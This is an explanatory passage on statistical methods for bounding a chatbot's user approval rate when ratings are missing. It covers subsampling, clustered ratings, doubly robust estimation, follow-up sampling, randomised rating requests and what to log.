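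Suppose two AI judges each give a lower limit on the approval rate, and both limits would be 0.70 with unlimited data. In one sample, the estimates are 0.72 and 0.69. The analyst uses the higher one, 0.72, which is too high by chance. In fresh samples, either judge could have the higher limit. But the bootstrap resamples data in which the first judge's limit is 0.03 higher, so the second judge has the higher limit too rarely. The bootstrap therefore doesn't accurately estimate how the higher of the two limits varies from sample to sample.

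The linear programs for the AI judge's scores have the same problem. Several sets of response odds can tie for the lowest or highest average rating in the population, and sampling error then determines which one the program selects. Chen and colleagues explain that the ordinary bootstrap concentrates on the solution selected in the original sample and doesn't reproduce the switching between tied solutions that occurs across samples.

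They use subsampling instead. For 1,000 outputs, the procedure could work as follows.

1. Draw 100 outputs without replacement and recalculate the bound.
2. Subtract the bound from the full sample, and repeat many times to get a distribution of differences.
3. Multiply the differences by √(100/1,000), or 0.316, because sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.
4. Use the percentiles of the rescaled differences to set the confidence limits.

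In subsamples of 100, sampling errors are about three times as large as in the full sample. A three-point lead that arose by chance is small compared with these errors, so which judge leads varies between subsamples much as it would between fresh samples. The method relies on large samples, and the subsamples must keep growing as the full sample grows while becoming an ever smaller fraction of it.

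Chen and colleagues suggest subsamples of n^(2/3) or n^(3/4) observations, which is about 2,150 or 5,600 for the feedback button's 100,000 conversations. The smaller subsample would contain only about 86 ratings, 26 of them negative, so it would give little evidence of how the judge scores disapproved conversations. A developer with ratings this sparse should check that both sizes give similar limits.

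Chen and colleagues build an interval for the whole identified set from a 97.5% lower confidence limit for the lower bound and a 97.5% upper confidence limit for the upper bound. In large samples, the chance that at least one limit misses its bound is at most 5%.

Chen and colleagues compared the bootstrap with subsampling in a simulation with ratings from 1 to 6 and a yes/no judge. Customers who would give a 1 or a 6 were the most likely to respond, and 90% of them left a rating, compared with 20% of those who would give a 4. The identified set for the mean rating ran from 3.893 to 4.132, and the true mean was 3.900. Chen and colleagues drew samples of 50,000 to 1,000,000 customers and calculated one-sided limits for the lower bound, 3.893, with a target coverage of 90%. The bootstrap's upper limit was above 3.893 only 82% of the time, while its lower limit was below 3.893 95% of the time.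 Subsampling's coverage was close to 90% for both limits.

The 82% does not mean that an interval for the whole set would have been too short, because that interval uses the lower limit of the lower bound, which was too cautious in this simulation. The upper limit of the lower bound would matter to an analyst who wanted to show that the data allow a mean as low as some stated value. The error can also go the other way, as in the example with two judges, where the combined lower bound tends to be too high, which can make the interval too short.

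### Subsampling in autobounds

A developer who handles missing ratings, rating errors and several assumptions at once may not have a formula for the bounds. Duarte and colleagues released software called autobounds in 2024 for such problems. The user specifies the quantity of interest, a diagram of which variables affect which, any further assumptions, and the data. The software then searches for the smallest and largest values of that quantity across all populations consistent with these inputs. It was originally limited to variables with a fixed set of categories, which is enough for approval ratings.

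In *Learning From Imperfect Research Designs*, Cooper, Duarte and colleagues (2026) report that the original software's confidence intervals were often too wide to be useful. They replaced the original method with subsampling, using subsamples of n^(2/3) observations by default. In the first version's simulations, this made the part of the width due to sampling error 3.8 to 7.1 times smaller and left the part due to missing information unchanged. They describe their simulations as evidence that the method is useful in practice, not as proof of its coverage, and warn that it may perform worse with samples of 100 or fewer.

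In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, sampling error becomes more important as the assumptions become stronger. In simulated data on college education and voting, the bounds on the effect of college ran from −0.16 to 0.84, and the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.86. They then assumed that, at any given level of education, people from richer families were at least as likely to vote as people from poorer ones. This raised the lower bound to 0.10 but its confidence limit only to 0.04, so the gap between the two grew from 0.02 to 0.06.

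### Many ratings from one user

The calculations so far treat every output as independent. But one user may have many conversations and tend to approve or disapprove of them all, and a strict rater may reject outputs that others would accept. Such ratings contain less information than the same number of ratings from different people.

If each person contributes m outputs and any two outputs from the same person have a correlation of r, the usual standard error is too small by a factor of

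√(1 + (m − 1)r).

Suppose 50 raters each received 20 of the panel's 1,000 outputs and the correlation is 0.1. The standard errors are then 1.7 times as large, and the interval for the approval rate widens from 0.697–0.840 to 0.680–0.854. The worst-case bounds showed that approval was below 85%, and that conclusion survived the allowance for independent sampling error. It does not survive this modest correlation. (The calculation treats the 50 raters as a sample from a larger pool whose approval the developer wants to know.)

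Dependence between conversations from the same user adds almost no sampling error to the feedback button's worst-case bounds. If 10,000 users each had ten conversations and treated all ten identically, the lower bound's standard error would still be less than 0.002. Dependence has a larger effect on the margin of error for the 70% approval rate among rated conversations, which would rise from 1.4 to 4.5 percentage points if 400 users each left ten identical ratings.

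A few very active users can have an even larger effect. Suppose 2,000 users leave one rating each, and another 20 leave 100 each, each repeating a single verdict. The 4,000 ratings from these 2,020 people then give about as much information as 79 independent ratings, and the margin of error is 10 points.

The analyst can allow for correlation among a user's conversations by adding up each user's contributions and then measuring how the totals vary between users. The result is called a cluster-robust standard error, where each user is a cluster of related observations. An analyst who uses subsampling should also draw whole users instead of single conversations.

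### The doubly robust estimator

*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) studies dependence and missing ratings together. It uses the doubly robust estimator, which assumes that ratings are missing at random and gives a single estimate.

The estimator needs two models. One predicts the chance of approval, μ(x), from an output's recorded features x, and the other predicts the chance of a rating, π(x). Let Y be 1 for approval and 0 for disapproval, and let R be 1 if the output has a rating and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average over all n outputs of

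μ(x) + R(Y − μ(x))/π(x).

The first term predicts the verdict on every output. The second corrects these predictions using their errors on the rated outputs. It gives more weight to rated outputs that were unlikely to be rated, because each one represents more unrated outputs.

The estimator is doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right. In the earlier split of the feedback-button data, approval among the rated is 65% for programming and 85% for everything else, and the chances of a rating are 15% and 1.25%, respectively. The next table shows the results when the analyst ignores topic in one or both models.

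| Predicted approval | Predicted chance of a rating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| By topic | By topic | 0.81 |
| 70% for every conversation | By topic | 0.81 |
| By topic | 4% for every conversation | 0.81 |
| 70% for every conversation | 4% for every conversation | 0.70 |

This protection does not apply when users' verdicts affect whether they leave a rating. If disapproving users were twice as likely as approving users to leave a rating within each topic, the true approval rate would be 89.3%, but the estimator would still give 81%. Zeng and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis that measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both whether users leave a rating and their verdicts to overturn a result.

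Zeng and colleagues' main theoretical result is that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of outputs if one user's contributions to the estimate are independent of each other. If they are identical and every user has the same number of outputs, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of users. Partial dependence gives a rate between these. Earlier results for this estimator required a fixed maximum number of outputs per user. Zeng and colleagues allow this maximum to grow, provided its square becomes negligible relative to the total number of outputs. If the feedback button's most active user had 300 of the 100,000 conversations, that ratio would be 0.9, so the analyst should be wary of the usual normal approximation.

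The estimator can also be unstable when the chance of a rating is close to zero, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge. Each rating outside programming has a weight of 1/0.0125, or 80, so ten such ratings from one user count as 800 conversations in the correction.

The models can also let the chance of a rating depend on a summary of the conversation so far, since a user who has just received two bad answers may be less likely to rate the third. In a simulation where both the ratings and the outcomes depended on past events, including the right summary gave smaller errors than using only current information.

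Another simulation had 10,000 observations in groups of about 3 to 100. Over 500 repetitions, the cluster-robust intervals covered the true average about 95% of the time, while intervals that assumed independence covered it less often.

Zeng and colleagues then tested the methods on OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations whose messages people had labelled for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. They used 81,937 messages from 9,808 conversation trees, each starting with one prompt and branching into different replies. They treated each tree as a cluster and hid some of the labels, with probabilities that depended on each message's content. The plain averages of the remaining labels were biased, and their confidence intervals did not contain the true averages. The doubly robust estimates were closer to the true averages. For humour, the cluster-robust interval contained the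 true average, but the interval that assumed independence did not.

In a second test, the chance of hiding a label depended on the conversation so far. The adjustment brought the estimates closer to the truth for quality, humour and toxicity, but Zeng and colleagues do not report an improvement for creativity. Allowing for dependence made the intervals at least 10% wider.

Both tests hid labels in a way that made them missing at random, so they don't show whether real users' ratings satisfy that assumption. The clusters were conversation trees rather than people, so if one person labelled messages in many trees, even the cluster-robust intervals could be too short.

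## Collecting ratings so that the bounds narrow

The feedback-button chatbot has 96,000 unrated conversations. Asking all of those users for a rating would be expensive and annoying, but a developer can learn a lot by asking a few hundred chosen at random.

Suppose the developer draws 500 of the unrated conversations at random, writes to their users and gets 400 verdicts, 320 of them approvals. If the 100 users who still didn't answer all disapprove, approval in this sample is 320/500, or 0.64. If they all approve, it is 420/500, or 0.84. Apart from sampling error, the same limits apply to all 96,000 unrated conversations, because the 500 are a random draw from them. The overall approval rate therefore lies between

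0.028 + 0.96 × 0.64 = 0.642 and 0.028 + 0.96 × 0.84 = 0.834.

The worst-case bounds ran from 0.028 to 0.988, so the 400 extra verdicts cut the width from 96 percentage points to 19. Allowing for sampling error at the 95% level widens the interval to 0.609 to 0.860. The whole interval is still above 0.5, which supports the conclusion that a majority approves.

### Follow-up sampling

Let q be the share of the follow-up sample who respond and b the approval among them. The worst-case bounds on approval among the unrated are then qb and qb + 1 − q. Putting these into θ = pa + (1 − p)u gives

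pa + (1 − p)qb ≤ θ ≤ pa + (1 − p)(qb + 1 − q),

and the width is

(1 − p)(1 − q).

This is the share of outputs that would still have no verdict if the developer followed up all the unrated ones. As with the earlier bounds, a larger sample would reduce the sampling error but not the width.

Hansen and Hurwitz proposed this design in *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946). Their survey begins with cheap postal questionnaires, then sends interviewers to a random sample of the people who didn't reply. They worked out how many questionnaires and interviews to use, assuming that everyone in the follow-up responds, so q = 1 and the data give a single unbiased estimate. Neusy, Beaumont and colleagues, in *Non-response follow-up for business surveys* (2022), call this assumption strong and no longer realistic. The design is still in use. The American General Social Survey followed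 up a subsample of nonrespondents in 2004 (Smith, *The Subsampling of Nonrespondents on the 2004 General Social Survey*, 2006), and the Canadian Social Survey restricted its telephone follow-up in a similar way (Mather, Boulet and Brennan, *Subsampling for Non-Response Follow-Up in Social Surveys*, 2024).

In *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) dropped the assumption that everyone responds to the follow-up and applied worst-case bounds to people who answered neither the first request nor the follow-up. They note that Cochran's 1977 textbook covered both follow-up sampling and worst-case bounds without mentioning that the two could be combined. In their survey experiment on political polarization, 536 of 1,980 people didn't complete the second questionnaire. The researchers raised the payment from $1 to $4 for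 a random 100 of them, and 72 answered. The bounds on the experiment's effect became 3.6 times narrower, though they still included zero.

A follow-up can also replace some of the assumptions in earlier sections with measurements. An approval rate between 0.642 and 0.834 means that the response ratio, k, is between 0.77 and 2.16, which rules out values such as 1/5 and 5. A developer can also use the 400 verdicts to check the AI judge. The exclusion assumption implies that the judge gives a yes to about 80% of the 320 approvals, as it did for conversations with a thumbs-up, and to about 30% of the 80 disapprovals. With samples this small, the check would reliably detect only large differences, particularly among the disapprovals, and the 100 users who never answered could still be different.

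### Measuring the same people's approval

The calculation assumes that users give the same verdict in the follow-up as they would have given with the button. Coppock and colleagues call this outcome stability. The assumption can fail if the second round uses a different method, such as a phone call instead of a form, if a payment affects people's answers, or if users have had time to change their minds. A developer who wants first impressions should therefore follow up within hours. If the approval rate is meant to measure whether the help worked, a later verdict is better, and the button ratings were collected too early. Asking a few hundred users who did click to rate the same conversation again would show how often verdicts change.

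The developer also has to keep the follow-up sample random. Neusy and colleagues advise closing the first round before drawing this sample, because late replies make it hard to get an unbiased estimate. *Strategies for subsampling nonrespondents for economic programs* recommends contacting only the cases in the random subsample. If staff instead pursue whichever users seem easiest to reach, they will get another self-selected group.

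If hired raters replaced the users, they would return nearly all 500 verdicts, but u would then be the raters' approval of the unrated conversations, while a would still be the users' approval of the rated ones. The formula would combine them into a rate that describes neither group. Outsiders may also be poor judges of a user's satisfaction, as the earlier comparison of annotators suggested. A developer who is content to measure hired raters' approval should have them judge a random sample of all conversations, as in the rating panel. Otherwise, it is better to treat the raters' verdicts like an AI judge's scores, as an imperfect signal of what the users thought.

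### Randomly assigned requests

Another way to get more ratings is to ask for them during the conversation. Suppose 10,000 randomly chosen conversations end with a request for a rating. Users rate 3,000 of them (30%), and 2,340 of those ratings (78%) are positive. Users who see no request rate 4% of conversations, and 70% of those ratings are positive.

The worst-case bounds for the prompted group are 0.234 and 0.934. Random assignment gives both groups the same approval rate, apart from chance, so the rate must lie within both groups' bounds. The unprompted group's interval, 0.028 to 0.988, contains the prompted group's, so the combined interval is 0.234 to 0.934. The unprompted group can narrow the prompted group's interval only if the request discourages some people from rating.

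If leaving a rating had nothing to do with the verdict, the two groups would have the same positive share. The gap between 70% and 78% is far too large to be due to chance with samples of this size, so either the people who rate are unrepresentative in at least one group, or the request changed some verdicts.

With two more assumptions, the developer can calculate approval among the people whom the request brought in. One is monotonicity, which here means that a request never stops anybody from rating. The other is that the request doesn't alter the verdict. Positive ratings then rose from 2.8% to 23.4% of conversations because of people who rate only when asked, and these people account for 26% of conversations. Their approval is

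(0.234 − 0.028)/(0.30 − 0.04) = 0.792.

| Users who | Share of conversations | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Rate without a request | 4% | 70% |
| Rate only after a request | 26% | 79.2% |
| Don't rate either way | 70% | unknown |

Extending a trend among respondents to people who never respond can fail badly, as a survey in Norway shows. If the more reluctant users approve more often, an analyst might assume that the 70% who never rate approve at least as often as the 26% who needed a request. The approval rate would then be between 0.789 and 0.934.

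### Randomised incentives in Norway

In April 2020 Norway's national statistics agency invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to take a survey about work during the COVID-19 lockdown. It randomly gave them a 0%, 1%, 5%, 7% or 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110 if they completed it. *Selection in Surveys* (Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues, 2021) stud
ies the 92% assigned to the online version. About 46% of those offered no incentive took part, compared with about 52% of those given a 7% or 10% chance. The agency could link everyone in the sample to official records of jobs and earnings, so the researchers had this information even for people who didn't take part.

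These are the results for the share of adults who had a job before the lockdown.

| Method | Share employed |
|---|---|
| Official records | 57% |
| Participants with no incentive | 63% |
| Participants with a high incentive | 68% |
| Worst-case bounds | 30–83% |
| Worst-case bounds using the random incentives | 34–83% |
| Linear extrapolation to nonparticipants | 77% |
| Standard selection model | 83% |

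The higher incentive made the participants less representative. Reweighting them by age, sex, schooling and immigration status, or by characteristics of their municipality, left most of the bias across the six outcomes studied, and sometimes increased it. Researchers could detect the problem without the official records, because the incentives were assigned at random and the groups answered the survey questions differently. For example, 7.5% of participants offered no incentive had applied for unemployment benefits, compared with 10.4% of those offered a high incentive.

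The extrapolations failed because people who took part because of the incentive were more likely to have had a job than people who would have taken part anyway. From this, the methods predicted that nonparticipants would be even more likely to have had a job, but they were less likely. Dutz and colleagues suggest that some nonparticipants saw the invitation and thought the reward too small for their time, while others never saw it. Reminders reach the second group, and people who took part only after the last major reminder were less likely to have had a job (55%) than those who responded earlier without needing an incentive (65%).

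*A Survey Selection Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes extrapolating from the difference between early and late respondents, which requires no randomisation. In Norway, this method would have moved the employment estimate in the right direction, while extrapolating from the incentives moved it in the wrong direction. Without the official records, an analyst would have had little basis for choosing between the two methods.

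Dutz and colleagues built a model with both kinds of nonparticipant. Its bounds contained the true value for five of the six outcomes, but they depended on an assumption, made with advice from the agency's survey experts, that 40% of people never saw an invitation. Also assuming linearity gave narrower bounds, but these could still be far from the true value. The bounds on average monthly earnings before the lockdown were $4,171 and $4,376, when the true figure was $3,096. A chatbot developer can avoid guessing how many users never saw a request by recording whether each request appeared on the user's screen.

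### Whether asking changes the answer

Asking users for a rating might change the rating they give as well as their chance of giving one. A pop-up that interrupts their work could annoy them into a thumbs-down, and a friendly "Did this help?" could prompt a polite thumbs-up.

In the example, even a fairly small effect of wording could mislead. If eight in every 100 raters in the prompted group gave a thumbs-up only because of the friendly wording, the group's real approval would be 70%, the same as in the unprompted group. Approval among the people who rated only because they were asked would then also be 70%, not 79.2%, and the apparent evidence of selection would be an effect of the wording.

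The Norwegian incentives don't seem to have affected people's answers. About 98% of participants' answers on whether they had applied for unemployment benefits matched the official records, with little variation between incentive groups. Dutz and colleagues also applied Lee's trimming bounds to the incentives' direct effect on the answers and found it close to zero. But opinions about a chatbot are probably easier to influence than answers to a factual question about benefits, and the researchers say that assuming stable answers is less attractive for questions about attitudes.

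The trimming check would give the chatbot developer no information. In Norway, the incentives added only a few points to the participation rate, so most participants in every group would have taken part anyway. With the feedback button, only 4 of every 30 raters in the prompted group would have rated without a request. Those four could all have rated positively or all negatively, so their approval rate when prompted could be anything from 0 to 1.

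A better check is to randomise the wording of the request too. If a neutral request and a friendly one get equal response rates but different shares of positive ratings, the wording is probably affecting either the ratings people give or who responds, and either is a problem. Equal shares would be reassuring, though both wordings might still annoy people equally. It also helps to assign requests by user instead of by conversation, since a request in one conversation may affect whether the same person rates the next.

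### More outputs or more answers

The rating panel's developer might have money either to send out more outputs or to recover some of the 100 missing verdicts. Dominitz and Manski (2017), in *More Data or Better Data?*, compare such choices by the largest mean squared error that the midpoint of the estimated bounds could have. If N is the number of ratings obtained, this is

¼[p²/N + (1 − p)²].

The first term comes from sampling error and shrinks as ratings accumulate. The second is the square of half the distance between the bounds, and only a higher response rate reduces it. The square root converts the result back to percentage points.

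| Panel | Outputs | Ratings | Largest root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 1,000 | 900 | 5.2 points |
| Twice as many outputs | 2,000 | 1,800 | 5.1 points |
| Half the missing verdicts recovered | 1,000 | 950 | 2.9 points |
| Small panel with no missing verdicts | 92 | 92 | 5.2 points |

Fifty verdicts on outputs that raters had skipped help far more than 900 verdicts on new outputs. By this measure, 92 outputs with complete verdicts are worth as much as 1,000 with a 90% response rate. The developer should therefore prefer the smaller, complete set as long as each of its ratings costs less than about 9.8 times the price of an ordinary one. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey reached a similar conclusion about the Kinsey report, advising that an interview with one person who had refused was worth much more time and money than an interview with a new subject.

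The size of the advantage depends on how the developer measures precision, as Tetenov found when comparing several measures. The panel's 95% interval for the approval rate is 14.3 points wide. Doubling the number of outputs would narrow it to about 13.1 points, and recovering 50 verdicts, 40 of them approvals, would narrow it to 9.3. By this measure, recovering the verdicts improves precision about four times as much as doubling the outputs, instead of 20 times as much.

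The same reasoning applies to a follow-up with a fixed number of requests. Suppose the feedback-button developer can send 2,000 requests, and each has a 20% chance of producing a verdict, a 5% chance of a refusal and a 75% chance of no reply. The developer can ask 2,000 people once each or ask fewer people repeatedly until each one gives a verdict or refuses.

| Most requests per person | People in the follow-up | Expected verdicts | Response rate, q | Width of the bounds |
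|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 77 points |
| 2 | 1,143 | 400 | 35% | 62 points |
| 5 | 656 | 400 | 61% | 37 points |
| No limit | 500 | 400 | 80% | 19 points |

Every row yields 400 verdicts for the same money, but the bounds are four times as wide in the first row as in the last. Neusy and colleagues studied this choice in simulations with business survey data. The smallest follow-up sample that would, on average, use up the budget gave the highest expected response rate and came close to minimising the error of the estimates. Their model, like this table, assumes that the chance of an answer stays constant from one request to the next. Real users may lose patience, so the last row is optimistic.

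Some survey researchers prefer the cheaper ratings. A post by Healthcare Economist quotes a 2013 article by Davern, who reported that accepting a response rate of 26% instead of 45% could roughly double the effective sample size for the same money. In the study he cited, none of 33 estimates would have been statistically different at the lower rate. This is useful evidence about the people who respond only to more persistent requests, but not about the 55% who didn't respond even to those.

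In the Norwegian survey, the participants' average was more biased when the response rate was higher, but the worst-case bounds were narrower. They were 54 points wide without an incentive and 48 with a high one, and still contained the truth. More responses always help an analyst who reports bounds, provided the responses are accurate, but they may move the plain average further from the truth.

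### What to record

Much of this analysis is impossible if the developer keeps only the ratings. Calculating the rated share requires a log of every output shown, including those that nobody rated. Each entry should include an anonymous user identifier so that the analyst can allow for several conversations from one person. If the developer samples outputs or assigns requests at random, the log should also include the probability used.

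For each request, the developer should record when it was due, whether it appeared, its wording, and whether the user answered, dismissed it or did nothing. Neusy and colleagues similarly distinguish between a response, a final refusal and a case still in progress. A user who closes the request has chosen not to answer, unlike one who left before it appeared. The developer should also record the time of each verdict, to separate late ratings from follow-up answers and to show when a user has changed their mind.

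Recording why verdicts are missing can narrow the panel's bounds without collecting more ratings. Suppose that raters skipped 40 of the 100 unrated outputs and ran out of time before reaching the other 60. If they worked through the outputs in random order, the 60 are close to a random subset, and the developer can base the estimate on the 940 outputs that raters did open. The approval rate then lies between 720/940 and 760/940, or 0.766 and 0.809, so the width falls from 10 points to about 4. Without a record of the skips, the developer would have to assume that raters might have skipped any of the 100 outputs.

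Finally, the log should keep each rater's and each AI judge's answer separately, since storing only vote counts made the range for the toxicity data much wider. Each judge's entry should include the model version, the exact prompt and the score before any cut-off. Each rater's entry should include an identifier and the original verdict, even if a senior colleague later overrules it, because the developer needs both verdicts to estimate how often that rater is wrong.
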